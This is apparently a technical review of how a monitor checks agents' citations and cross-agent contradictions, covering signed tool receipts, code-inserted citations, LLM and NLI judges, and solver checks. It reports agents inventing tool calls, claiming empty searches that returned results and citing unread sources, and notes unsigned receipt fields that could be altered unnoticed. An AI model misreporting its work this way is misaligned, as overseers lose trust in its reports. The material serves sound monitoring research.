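A reference can pass every existence check even if Worker A took the figure 412 from a search result without opening the article. It can also pass if 412 is the number of people the trial screened rather than the number it enrolled. The team's logs can show what Worker A opened. To find out whether the article supports the claim, the monitor has to compare the claim with the article's text.

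### Tool receipts

When an agent uses a tool, the model only writes the request. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, runs the search or fetches the page and returns the result. It can therefore keep a record that the model can't alter. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system whose runtime writes a signed tool receipt for every call. For Worker A's search, the receipt might look like this:

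| Field | Content | Covered by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| ID | A unique code | Yes |
| Tool name | Web search | Yes |
| Input hash | A short code computed from the query | Yes |
| Output hash | A short code computed from the full result | Yes |
| Time | 10:01 | Yes |
| Result count | 8 | No |
| Extracted facts | Titles and figures from the results | No |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |

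The runtime computes the signature from the first five fields and a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that didn't happen. Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published format leaves the count and the extracted facts out of the signed text. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change either one unnoticed, unless the system also keeps the full result and recomputes both. Signing every field would be safer.

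The runtime gives the model the tool's result and the receipt's ID, and tells it to label each claim in its answer with a type of evidence and a receipt. The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the sources of knowledge. A program then checks each claim according to its label:

- For a direct tool result, it checks the signature and compares the stated counts and facts with the receipt.
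- For an inference, it checks that the facts behind the inference appear in a receipt.
- For a claim that a search found nothing, it checks that the result count is zero.
- For a claim from an outside source, it checks that the agent fetched that source.
- It flags a claim with no evidence as unverifiable.

In the drug-trial example, the records would contain a receipt for Worker A's search but none for fetching the article. The monitor could then tell the lead that Worker A cited an article it hadn't opened, which no bibliographic database could show. To check the number 412, the monitor has to look for it in a receipt for the cited source, because the search result also contained that number.

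In a team, the monitor also has to check the right agent's receipts. The writing agent has no receipt for the article either, so the monitor should use the claim record to trace the claim to Worker A and look for a receipt among that worker's receipts. Basu tested only single responses, so the results don't show how well this would work in a team.

The test had 1,800 scenarios in four languages. The response was correct in 600 of them, and the benchmark's developer had inserted an error into the other 1,200, with 200 examples of each type of error.

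| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found", although the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A web address the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative in the comparison, a classifier trained on features of the text, caught 68% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct responses. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91% for NabaOS, but the six types are equally common and their detection rates average only 87%.

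Detection was lowest for invented web addresses because NabaOS tried to fetch each address itself, and a website can block the request or change the page. Fetching the address again is meant for agents whose tool calls the runtime doesn't control. When the runtime controls them, a missing receipt shows that the agent never opened the page, whether or not the page exists.

The inserted errors were simple, such as changing three emails to five, so NabaOS would probably catch fewer errors in real messages. A receipt can't reliably expose a misleading paraphrase, and it remains valid even if the tool returned a false figure. NabaOS also relies on the model to supply the labels, which models did in 85% to 92% of responses. It treats an unlabelled response as having no evidence, and it may miss an inference that the model labels as a tool result. It can still detect a missing receipt or a wrong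 count without the labels.

### Citations inserted by code

Receipts expose an invented reference after the model has written it. A system can also stop the model from writing references at all. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes how academic search tools can do this:

1. A program retrieves records from an index and labels them R1, R2 and so on.
2. The model writes its answer and cites sources only by these labels.
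3. The program checks that every label belongs to a retrieved record. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.
4. The program replaces each label with the reference from the record.

The model never writes a title, author or DOI, so it cannot invent one. It could cite R9 when there are only eight records, but the program would catch that.

Sadeghi and Khajavi report in *Lab Notes* that FirstPrinciples made this change in its system for writing physics reports. When the model wrote the reference lists, the company's checker flagged 12 of 725 references, two of them entirely fabricated. After a program took over the lists, the checker flagged 2 of 907, both for minor faults. Tay checked 100 references from two commercial search tools, Consensus and Undermind, and found that all were real, although some had small errors such as a wrong year.

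In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested a research assistant that answers from a group's own collection of papers. A separate program checks the citations after each answer. Across 300 references to papers that don't exist, the assistant never fabricated a citation to its collection. When the researchers removed the paper that contained the answer, the assistant using Qwen models declined to answer about nine in ten of the questions it had previously answered correctly. With a smaller model from OpenAI, it declined about eight in ten.

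Code also copies any errors in the index. It will cite an invented paper in a correctly formatted reference if the index lists one, and if a record has the wrong author, every agent that uses the record will repeat the mistake.

Letting a model edit the records leaves more room for error. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three models with web search by asking them to write references for 931 papers, and 50.9% of the references were correct in every field. A program then looked up a record for each paper and the model revised its reference, which raised the share to 78.3%. This figure may be too high because the program had also supplied part of the answer key. For medical papers, the program returned a usable record for only 49% of the versions it looked up, largely because of paywalls.

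Inserting citations with code also doesn't stop a model from attaching the wrong label to a sentence or misreading the paper. In the FirstPrinciples reports, the cited paper contradicted the claim in 65 of 3,293 cases before the change and 86 of 4,611 after it, about 2% both times.

### From a message to a verdict

To check support, a detector splits the message into claims, finds the relevant passage in each cited source, and judges whether the passage supports the claim. Worker A's sentence about enrolment and blood pressure contains two claims, and the article might support only one of them.

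| Claim | Relevant passage in the article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 patients | The researchers screened 412 people and enrolled 214 | Contradicted |
| The drug lowered blood pressure by 9 points | Blood pressure fell by 9 points more than with a placebo | Supported |

A program that searched the article for "412" would find it and might accept the claim. The judge has to detect that the number refers to screening. If the checker had read only an abstract that didn't mention enrolment, its verdict should be "not enough evidence" until it had read the full text.

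The verdict can come from a small model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. It can also come from an LLM judge, which usually costs more but can follow detailed instructions and read longer passages.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that covers all three steps. A language model extracts the claims, and another plans up to five rounds of web searches for each one. The program downloads the most promising pages and PDFs, divides them into blocks and uses embeddings to select up to about 1,500 words. An LLM judge then decides separately whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the content. If the judge can't decide, the claim goes to a model that can search the web itself.

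In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a collection of test questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper is real and the reference was correct, but according to the paper, SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

### How often real sources fail to support a claim

Fan and colleagues used this checker on conversations in which models had to cite sources for factual claims. The table shows the results for research questions, based on the abstracts of scientific papers.

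| Model | Wrong reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed most of the wrong references but far fewer of the unsupported claims. With search, about 46% of GPT-5.2's claims and 23% of Claude's had a correct reference that didn't support them. One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. They may have cited papers after seeing only extracts, much as Worker A did.

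Research agents showed a similar gap. Onweller and colleagues found that nearly all of the agents' links worked, but the linked sources supported only 48% of the claims GPT-5.4 cited them for. Among the eleven proprietary models tested, this share ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

More searching made the problem worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when combining many sources.

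The scoring probably makes these figures look worse than they are. A claim failed if the source contradicted it, but also if the judge was uncertain or found no mention of it. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences without a citation, including some it may not have been meant to support.

Other studies found much lower rates of unsupported claims. Rao and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of research reports in which the cited pages supported between 78% and 94% of the claims, depending on the system. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) checked 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims lacked support, depending on which of three LLM judges was used. The judges read each video's transcript, title and description but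 didn't see the video, so they could wrongly reject a claim that was supported only by something shown on screen.

In that audit, most unsupported claims overstated the video's point or added details it didn't contain, such as an exact percentage, rather than contradicting it. These errors are hard for an agent reading the message to notice because a precise figure makes a claim look better sourced.

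### Partial support

A checker can require a quotation from the agent with every claim and can then use ordinary code to confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested how much this helps. They gave 14 models sections of four medical guidelines and asked them 222 questions. An LLM judge then decided whether each quotation supported the whole claim.

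| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

For the last column, a language model searched the guideline sections for evidence that the quotation had left out. It found enough to raise Claude Opus 5's share from 37.1% to 85.1%. So in most cases where Claude's quotation was incomplete, Claude had chosen a poor quotation rather than invented the claim. The language model that searched for the evidence also decided whether it was sufficient, so it may have accepted some weak evidence.

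In one example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The passage it quoted supported the drug, dose and purpose but didn't mention the 12th week. Other claims turned "should" into "must", or extended advice for people with diabetes to all patients. Instructing models to quote evidence for every point improved most of their results but didn't eliminate the problem.

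A checker that accepts partial support would pass almost all of these claims, while one that requires full support would reject almost two thirds of Claude's, including many that the guidelines support. A monitor can avoid some of these errors by splitting the sentence into smaller claims and searching the whole source before it flags anything. It could then pass the dose and ask the worker for evidence only about the 12th week.

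### How reliable are the judges?

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Fan and colleagues compared their judge with two annotators, who took about ten hours to check more than 120 claims. The judge agreed with the annotators on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content, so the judge came fairly close to human consistency. An older checker, which read only the short extracts in search results, agreed with the annotators on 81.8% of the content.

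Agreement was lower in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where 15 researchers and an LLM judge agreed on whether the sources fully supported a claim for 69% of 80 claims. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers considered not fully supported. Agreement rose to 75% when the analysis excluded claims from the system that wrote most of the hard-to-interpret ones.

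Other studies report agreement corrected for chance, which was 0.81 and 0.86 with the two annotators in the guideline test. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports 0.79 to 0.88 for citation failures in models with web search, and *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports 0.82 for citations in Chinese legal reports. Agreement also varies by judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared verdicts on single sentences in summaries. The best judge disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the weakest on up to 29%.

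When most claims are supported, a checker can agree closely with human labels overall and still be poor at detecting unsupported claims. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages.

| Checker | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, a small model trained to check citations | 54% | 10% |
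| The checker built into OpenScholar, a research agent | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating answers | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa, an NLI model | 97% | 75% |

Most of the difference between checkers comes from how strict they are. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa caught the same share of unsupported claims, all three raised similar numbers of false alarms. In answers from actual research agents, the measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending mostly on the checker. The checkers largely agreed about which citations were supported, but when one flagged a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time. Two published error rates are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same checker with the same settings.

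The researchers also describe a way to set the threshold for a chosen recall. The checker gives every citation a support score, and the monitor flags those that score at or below a threshold. To set it, people label *n* unsupported citations, and a program ranks their scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1) × target recall⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold.

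This method works only if the labelled citations resemble the ones the monitor will see. The researchers set their threshold with unrelated passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. On more realistic errors, where the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim, the method caught only 37% with a threshold set for 90% recall and 61% with one set for 98%. A team using it should set the threshold with real errors from its own workers, although the monitor will then flag more correct citations.

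### Paywalls and long documents

If a paper is behind a paywall, a checker may be able to read only the abstract. That is often enough to check the paper's main result, but not a detail such as the number of people screened. FirstPrinciples' checker starts with the abstract and looks for the full text only if it needs to. If the abstract doesn't settle the claim and the full text isn't available, the verdict should be "undecided", because the missing text could support the claim.

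Long documents cause a similar problem even when they are free to read. Goo and colleagues found that reading only the beginning of a passage made unsupported citations appear several times more common, so their checker reads the whole passage in overlapping sections. Selecting passages by similar wording is also risky because a sentence that contradicts a claim often uses almost the same words as one that supports it. Word matching can suggest which passages to check, but a model still has to judge whether they support the claim.

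Unlike an outside checker, a monitor inside the team can save the text that each tool returns. Hirsch and colleagues used such logs instead of downloading the pages again, which avoided paywalls and pages that had changed. A receipt can't replace these logs because it contains only a hash of the text. If the log contains only the abstract, the monitor can also detect that Worker A hadn't read the full article.

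### Where unsupported claims enter a team

Hirsch and colleagues also provide some of the most direct evidence on messages between agents. Their method judges each agent only against the text it received, and they applied it to three open-source research systems. A language model extracted the passages that supported a sentence, and the method counted the sentence as a hallucination if those passages didn't cover all of it.

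The table shows the share of sampled sentences with a hallucination or a citation error.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent, summarising pages | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Research worker | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter writer | none | 61.6% | none |
| Lead | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The method's verdicts matched people's on 38 of 50 sentences (76%), so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the search agents is much larger. AI-Q's search agent summarised all the pages from a query together, whereas MS-Agent's summarised one page at a time. Their models also differed, but AI-Q's search agent made errors in only 3.8% of cases when it copied extracts from a single page. Combining sources therefore seems to cause many of the errors.

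More than half of the sentences sampled from AI-Q's research workers were hallucinations, which made up 79% of the workers' errors. Some reached the final report. In one case, a search agent fabricated a claim, and the research worker and the lead both passed it on faithfully, so checking the lead's text against the worker's message would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers then gave AI-Q's lead the original extracts in place of the workers' notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and telling the lead not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. Each figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller.

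A monitor could apply the same idea by comparing each worker's report with the saved pages before the lead reads it. In the drug-trial example, it would catch the screening mistake before any agent other than Worker A had used the figure of 412.

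## How can a program find messages that contradict each other?

When a monitor can't check a claim against its source, it can still find a problem by comparing the claim with other messages. In the drug-trial example, Worker B reported 214 patients where Worker A reported 412.

Models often don't mention a conflict unless someone asks, so the lead might not point out the difference by itself. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested models that had to follow two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. In ordinary answers, they mentioned some tension in half of the responses and stated the incompatibility in only 7%. Those conflicts were between instructions rather than facts, but the result is a good reason to compare the messages in a separate step.

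### From two messages to a verdict

The procedure has four steps:

1. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone.
2. Store its subject, attribute, value, unit, date and sender.
3. Retrieve earlier claims about the same thing.
4. Decide whether the new claim conflicts with any of them.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets two conditions for the first step. A reader must be able to understand the claim without the surrounding text, and the claim must keep the meaning it had in context. A language model lists the questions a reader would have about the claim and adds any answers the context gives. For "It enrolled 412 patients", a reader would ask which trial this was and whether 412 was the planned or the final number. If the message doesn't contain the answers, the program shouldn't guess. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*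 (2026) lets the model answer "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of producing a claim.

The rewriting must not correct errors. *AtomEval* (2026) instructs the model to keep numbers, dates and negations exactly as written and not to correct false claims. Otherwise, the model could replace a wrong figure with the right one and remove the error that the monitor is meant to detect.

After the second step, the claim record might hold this:

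| Field | Worker A's claim | Worker B's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The drug trial, by its registration number | The same trial |
| Attribute | Enrolment | Enrolment |
| Planned or actual | Not stated | Not stated |
| Value and unit | 412 patients | 214 patients |
| Date the figure applies to | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sender and time | Worker A, 10:02 | Worker B, 10:05 |

When Worker B's claim arrives, the monitor searches for earlier claims about this trial's enrolment, finds Worker A's, and checks whether the two conflict. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims as contradictory only if they concern the same subject and time, apply under the same conditions, and use the same way of measuring, and the writer has withdrawn neither. These criteria are meant for contradictions within one answer, but they also work for messages.

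Neither worker said which count they meant, so the system should label the messages a "possible conflict" until they do. If both meant the final count, the system still has to choose between the claims.

Suppose Worker A had written "planned to enrol 412" and Worker B "actually enrolled 214". The monitor would store planned and actual enrolment as different attributes and report no conflict.

### Why not compare every pair?

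Each of *n* claims can form a pair with *n* − 1 others, and counting them this way includes every pair twice. The number of pairs is therefore

n(n − 1) / 2

Comparing every claim with every other claim means checking 19,900 pairs for 200 claims and 79,800 pairs for 400. If a language model took one second per pair, checking 200 claims one pair at a time would take about five and a half hours. Even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms over so many pairs.

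Retrieval avoids the need to compare every pair of claims. If the monitor compares each new claim with only the ten most similar earlier ones, 200 claims need fewer than 2,000 comparisons. But if the contradicting claim isn't among those ten, no later step can find it.

In *CLASH*, As Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how many contradictions a search of this kind misses. They took 1,755 clauses from a local government's personnel policies, including 100 contradictions they had created by adding clauses. Comparing every clause with every other would have meant checking about 1.5 million pairs. Their program instead retrieved the 25 most similar clauses for each clause, which left about 31,000 pairs, or 2%. A small language model screened these and kept 490, including 92 of the 100 contradictions.

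Two additions improved the search. The first was a one-sentence summary, placed before each clause, describing what the clause covered and whom it applied to. In a second collection, of university regulations, the summaries raised the share of contradictions that appeared among the 20 closest results from 74% to 98%, but in the government policies they raised it only from 80% to 81%.

The second addition deals with the fact that a contradicting clause is about the same topic but has the opposite meaning. A language model writes a hypothetical clause that would contradict the original, and the program ranks each candidate by

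(1 − α) × similarity to the original + α × similarity to the hypothetical clause

With α set to 0.5, the share of contradictions among the 20 closest results in the government policies rose from 81% to 88%.

Searching for similar passages misses more contradictions when the passages were written independently. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a document system that checks each new passage against similar stored ones. Its similarity filter missed one of 211 contradictions made by changing a name or number in a copy of a document, but it missed 16% of 190 real contradictions between Wikipedia passages. Agents usually write their reports independently, so the 16% figure is probably a better guide.

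A program can also miss a contradiction because of timing. Zahweh and colleagues process new documents one at a time, because two conflicting documents that arrive together could each pass a check against a database that contains neither. A monitor needs to check messages one at a time too when several workers report at once.

Agents can also search for contradictions themselves. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) inserted 20 contradictions into each of 16 collections of software documentation. The agents posted their findings as messages in a shared store and searched it for related messages. In collections of 320 passages, one agent running Claude Sonnet 5 found 10.6% of the contradictions and a group of eight found 57.5%. With a smaller model and 160 passages, sixteen agents found 29.4%, while two systems in which every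 agent received the whole group's output never found more than 7%. The scoring ignored false alarms, so the test doesn't show how many the agents raised.

### Four ways to decide

Once the monitor has retrieved a pair, it can compare the claims in several ways.

| Method | What it catches well | Where it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule on stored values | Different values for the same attribute | Misses conflicts between differently described attributes |
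| Natural language inference model | Plain disagreements between short sentences | Flags sentences about different things |
| LLM judge | Conflicts that depend on context | Dismisses small differences; flags claims that only share a topic |
| Translation into logic for a solver | Conflicts that follow from rules or calculations | Gives wrong verdicts if the translation is wrong |

**Exact rules.** The bluntest rule belongs to the shared memory system of Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, which treats any second entry at the same address as a conflict. A more careful one comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, a shared memory for agents. For software projects, it files each claim under the key

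(entity, attribute, branch, environment)

where the branch is a version of the code and the environment is, for example, the test system or the live one. Two claims conflict if they have the same key but different values. A claim about the test system therefore never collides with one about the live system. In the drug-trial example, the key could be the trial, the attribute, the type of count and the date.

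A rule like this would catch the conflict between 412 and 214 every time, with almost no computation. But it works only if the program has filed both claims under the same key. It would miss a conflict between "enrolled 214 patients" and "gave the drug to 300 patients", since those are different attributes. The rule must also be limited to attributes that can have only one value, because a trial can have sites in both Athens and Bangkok. LatticeMind's developers found that the remaining errors in their software tests came mainly from extracting claims, and less from resolving conflicts between them.

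**Natural language inference.** A small inference model reads both sentences directly and needs no keys. Its main weakness is its training data, in which people labelled pairs of sentences on the assumption that both described the same scene. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where one sentence describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators called this a contradiction, although nothing suggests that it is the same car.

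Chen and colleagues tested such models on 1,143 pairs of a claim and a Wikipedia sentence, most of them unrelated. A model trained on five standard collections found 92% of the contradictions, but only 16% of its flags were correct. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model from 2023, found 59%, and 37% of its flags were correct. The test was harder than normal use because it included only pairs that another inference model had already misjudged or flagged. One pair combined a claim that the director Sabbir Khan made his debut in 2001 with a sentence in which "he" made his debut in 2009. Rewriting each claim to stand alone would prevent many of these errors.

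Sentence structure can also mislead these models. According to *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), a sentence beginning with "Even though" can get a high contradiction score, as if a person who helped a friend could not also have homework to do.

An LLM judge can take the text around each claim into account, and As Sami and colleagues tested how much this helps. They gave each judge the 490 pairs that had passed the screening, either alone or with five clauses from before and after each one.

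| Judge | What it read | Contradictions found, of 100 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | The two clauses | 81 | 29 |
| GPT-5.1 | With surrounding clauses | 76 | 5 |
| Phi-4, a small model | The two clauses | 92 | 214 |
| Phi-4 | With surrounding clauses | 65 | 9 |
| DeBERTa, an inference model | The two clauses | 62 | 41 |

Including the surrounding text removed most of the false alarms, because policies often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next. It also led GPT-5.1 to reject five contradictions it would otherwise have found. Letting the judge search for more context by itself made the results worse, partly because it used unrelated material it found to explain conflicts away.

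The false alarm counts are probably too low, because the researchers excluded any wrong flag that involved a clause they had inserted, reasoning that the insertion had caused it. The judges were much better at finding contradictions within one document (82% to 94%) than between two (55% to 59%), and contradictions between agents are more like the second kind.

The judge in the document system of Zahweh and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, had 95% precision and 79% recall on passages from altered documents. It typically missed pairs that were identical apart from one name or number, because it detected the difference but classified it as immaterial. "Enrolled 412" and "enrolled 214" are such a pair, so a monitor should compare numbers with a rule before using a judge. On the real Wikipedia contradictions, the judge caught 75% of the explicit ones and 54% of those that required reasoning.

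The judge's false alarms came mostly from passages that shared a topic but made no comparable claims. They became more common as passages grew longer, with precision falling from 92% when the new passage contained one claim to 82% when it contained six. The judge's stated confidence didn't help filter them out, because it was between 0.85 and 0.99 for every conflict reported in the sentence tests. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) found a related weakness in judges that compared legal claims with court opinions. They were good at recognising contradictions but worse at recognising when an opinion didn't address the claim.

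A monitor can also run these methods in sequence, starting with the one that needs the least compute. To find contradictions in companies' privacy policies, *Privacy Washing* (2026) first discards pairs with incompatible labels, then runs an inference model, and finally uses three LLM judges. It reports a contradiction if at least two of the judges agree.

**Logic.** A solver is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true. A language model first translates the claims, for example into

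enrolled = 412 and enrolled = 214

which the solver reports as impossible. "planned = 412 and enrolled = 214" is possible. If the monitor adds the rule that a trial can't treat more patients than it enrolled, the solver also finds the conflict between 214 enrolled and 300 treated that an exact rule would miss. It can find conflicts among three or more claims as well.

The solver's reasoning is reliable, so most errors come from the translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that models may omit part of a sentence or write a formula that covers more than the sentence does. Names also have to match, because a solver treats "enrolled" and "enrolment" as unrelated. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) solved this by giving the model a fixed list of 85 variables for the safety requirements of a dialysis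 machine. When they altered requirements, for example by changing a limit, the solver detected 249 of 256 changes.

Hall and Eiers also had the model translate each requirement five times. For 12 of the 64 requirements, it produced formulas with different meanings. In their example of a temperature range from 33 to 40 °C, the translations differed on whether the range included 33 and 40. A monitor could use the same test to find ambiguous claims and ask the sender what they mean before reporting a conflict.

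### Contradictions among answers to related questions

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, April 2026) applies solver checks to a series of statements. The researchers wrote 390 "case files", each containing facts and rules, and asked models five related questions at a time. For each question, the model had to decide whether a statement followed from the case file, contradicted it or remained unknown.

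After every answer, the model translates what it has committed itself to into logic. The solver then checks whether

case file ∧ answer 1 ∧ answer 2 ∧ … ∧ answer t

can be true, where ∧ means "and". An "unknown" answer adds nothing. If the formula can't be true, the solver returns a group of answers that conflict, and the model gets up to two attempts to repair them. It can change or weaken its latest answer or withdraw earlier ones, and the program prefers the repair that withdraws the fewest. If both attempts fail, the latest answer becomes "unknown".

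In one example, a language model answers that two meetings may overlap and later that all overlapping meetings stay within their room's capacity. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but together they violate the room's limit. The solver finds the conflict, and the model changes its first answer to "unknown".

The table shows how often all the answers in a group were compatible, along with the accuracy of single answers.

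| Model | Compatible: plain answers | Compatible: solver check only | Compatible: check and repair | Accuracy: plain answers | Accuracy: check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 88% | 94% | 80% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52% | 85% | 92% | 78% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 86% | 92% | 79% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 83% | 90% | 76% | 81% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 46% | 80% | 88% | 74% | 79% |

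Part of the gain in compatibility follows from the design, because replacing an answer with "unknown" always removes the conflict it caused. But the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%, so the models didn't simply refuse more questions. The solver contributed little to the gain in accuracy, since asking the models to reason step by step without it came within one percentage point of the full method. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised compatibility by only about four points, so the solver mainly makes answers agree with each other, which doesn't guarantee that they are correct.

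Checking and repair took about 50% longer than plain answering. The more common method, which is to sample 20 answers to each question and use the majority answer, took more than twice as long as plain answering and left contradictions in at least 37% of the groups.

Salla and colleagues tested single models, but a monitor could add workers' claims to the formula in the same way. Its translations would probably be less accurate than those in the study. Two people judged about 93% of the study's translations correct in a sample from the case files, which had precise rules and questions. Workers' reports are less precise, and no one gives the monitor a complete set of rules for clinical trials.

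### CLAIRE and the contradictions in Wikipedia

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues built CLAIRE, an agent that works on a much larger collection of claims, the English Wikipedia. It takes one fact and searches there for anything that contradicts it. They describe it in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (September 2025).

CLAIRE alternates between searching and judging, so the passages it finds can guide its next search. It takes up to ten steps and retrieves 15 passages per search. It can also look up how people or things with similar names differ and use a language model to explain a technical term. Finally, it gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1 and shows the evidence to a person.

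One conflict that needed this kind of search was about the age of the architect Lúcio Costa. The article on Oscar Niemeyer gives Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his birth date as February 1902, so he turned 34 that year. An exact rule would miss this conflict because one claim gives an age and the other a date.

Semnani and colleagues created WikiCollide, a benchmark of 955 facts from well-maintained Wikipedia articles, to measure how well programs detect such conflicts. They used a simple search to select facts that seemed likely to have a contradiction. People then examined the evidence and found contradictions for 331 of the facts, or 35%. More than half of the contradictions were differences in numbers, and 23% were off by one unit, such as a year.

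The table shows results on half of the benchmark. The ranking score is the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen inconsistent fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would get 50%.

| System, all using GPT-4o | Correct labels | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE | 69.3% | 75.1% |
| One search, then one verdict on all the passages | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| One search, then a verdict on each passage | 67.0% | 72.2% |

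These results are weak, since labelling every fact as consistent would have been right 59% of the time. CLAIRE's extra searching helped very little. Its real advantage may be even smaller, because the people who labelled the facts saw the evidence CLAIRE had found, and could easily have labelled a fact as consistent if CLAIRE had missed the contradiction. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do considerably better.

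CLAIRE was more useful as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with it than with their usual tools.

The researchers also estimated how common contradictions are in Wikipedia, which many people check. They ran CLAIRE on 700 facts drawn at random. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample. The other 21 flags, almost half, were wrong. With 99% confidence, the share for all of Wikipedia lies between 1.6% and 5.0%, not counting contradictions that CLAIRE missed. No one has made a similar estimate for messages between agents.

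### Differences that aren't contradictions

Many wrong flags come from claims that differ but can both be true. CLAIRE and the other systems often confused people with the same name. For example, one fact gave Jonathan Browning's birth year as 1859 and another article gave it as 1805, but the first man was the son of the second, a gunmaker.

A trial could have enrolled 120 patients by March and 214 by September, so messages that give these two figures don't necessarily contradict each other. The monitor should compare only figures for the same date or overlapping periods. CLAIRE mistook such differences for contradictions when extraction had dropped a fact's date.

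Prompts written for agent memory can also make a monitor mistake updates for contradictions. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), the judge has to answer "contradict" even when the world has changed, because the system then replaces the old fact with the new one. A monitor with the same prompt would report every update as an error. Message order doesn't always show which claim is current. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) includes test cases in which someone changes a value and later changes it back.

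Two rules conflict only if both apply to some situation and no single action can satisfy both, according to the definition by As Sami and colleagues. So a leave policy for professors can't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff. Similarly, a 5-point drop in blood pressure among patients over 65 doesn't contradict an average drop of 9 points among all patients.

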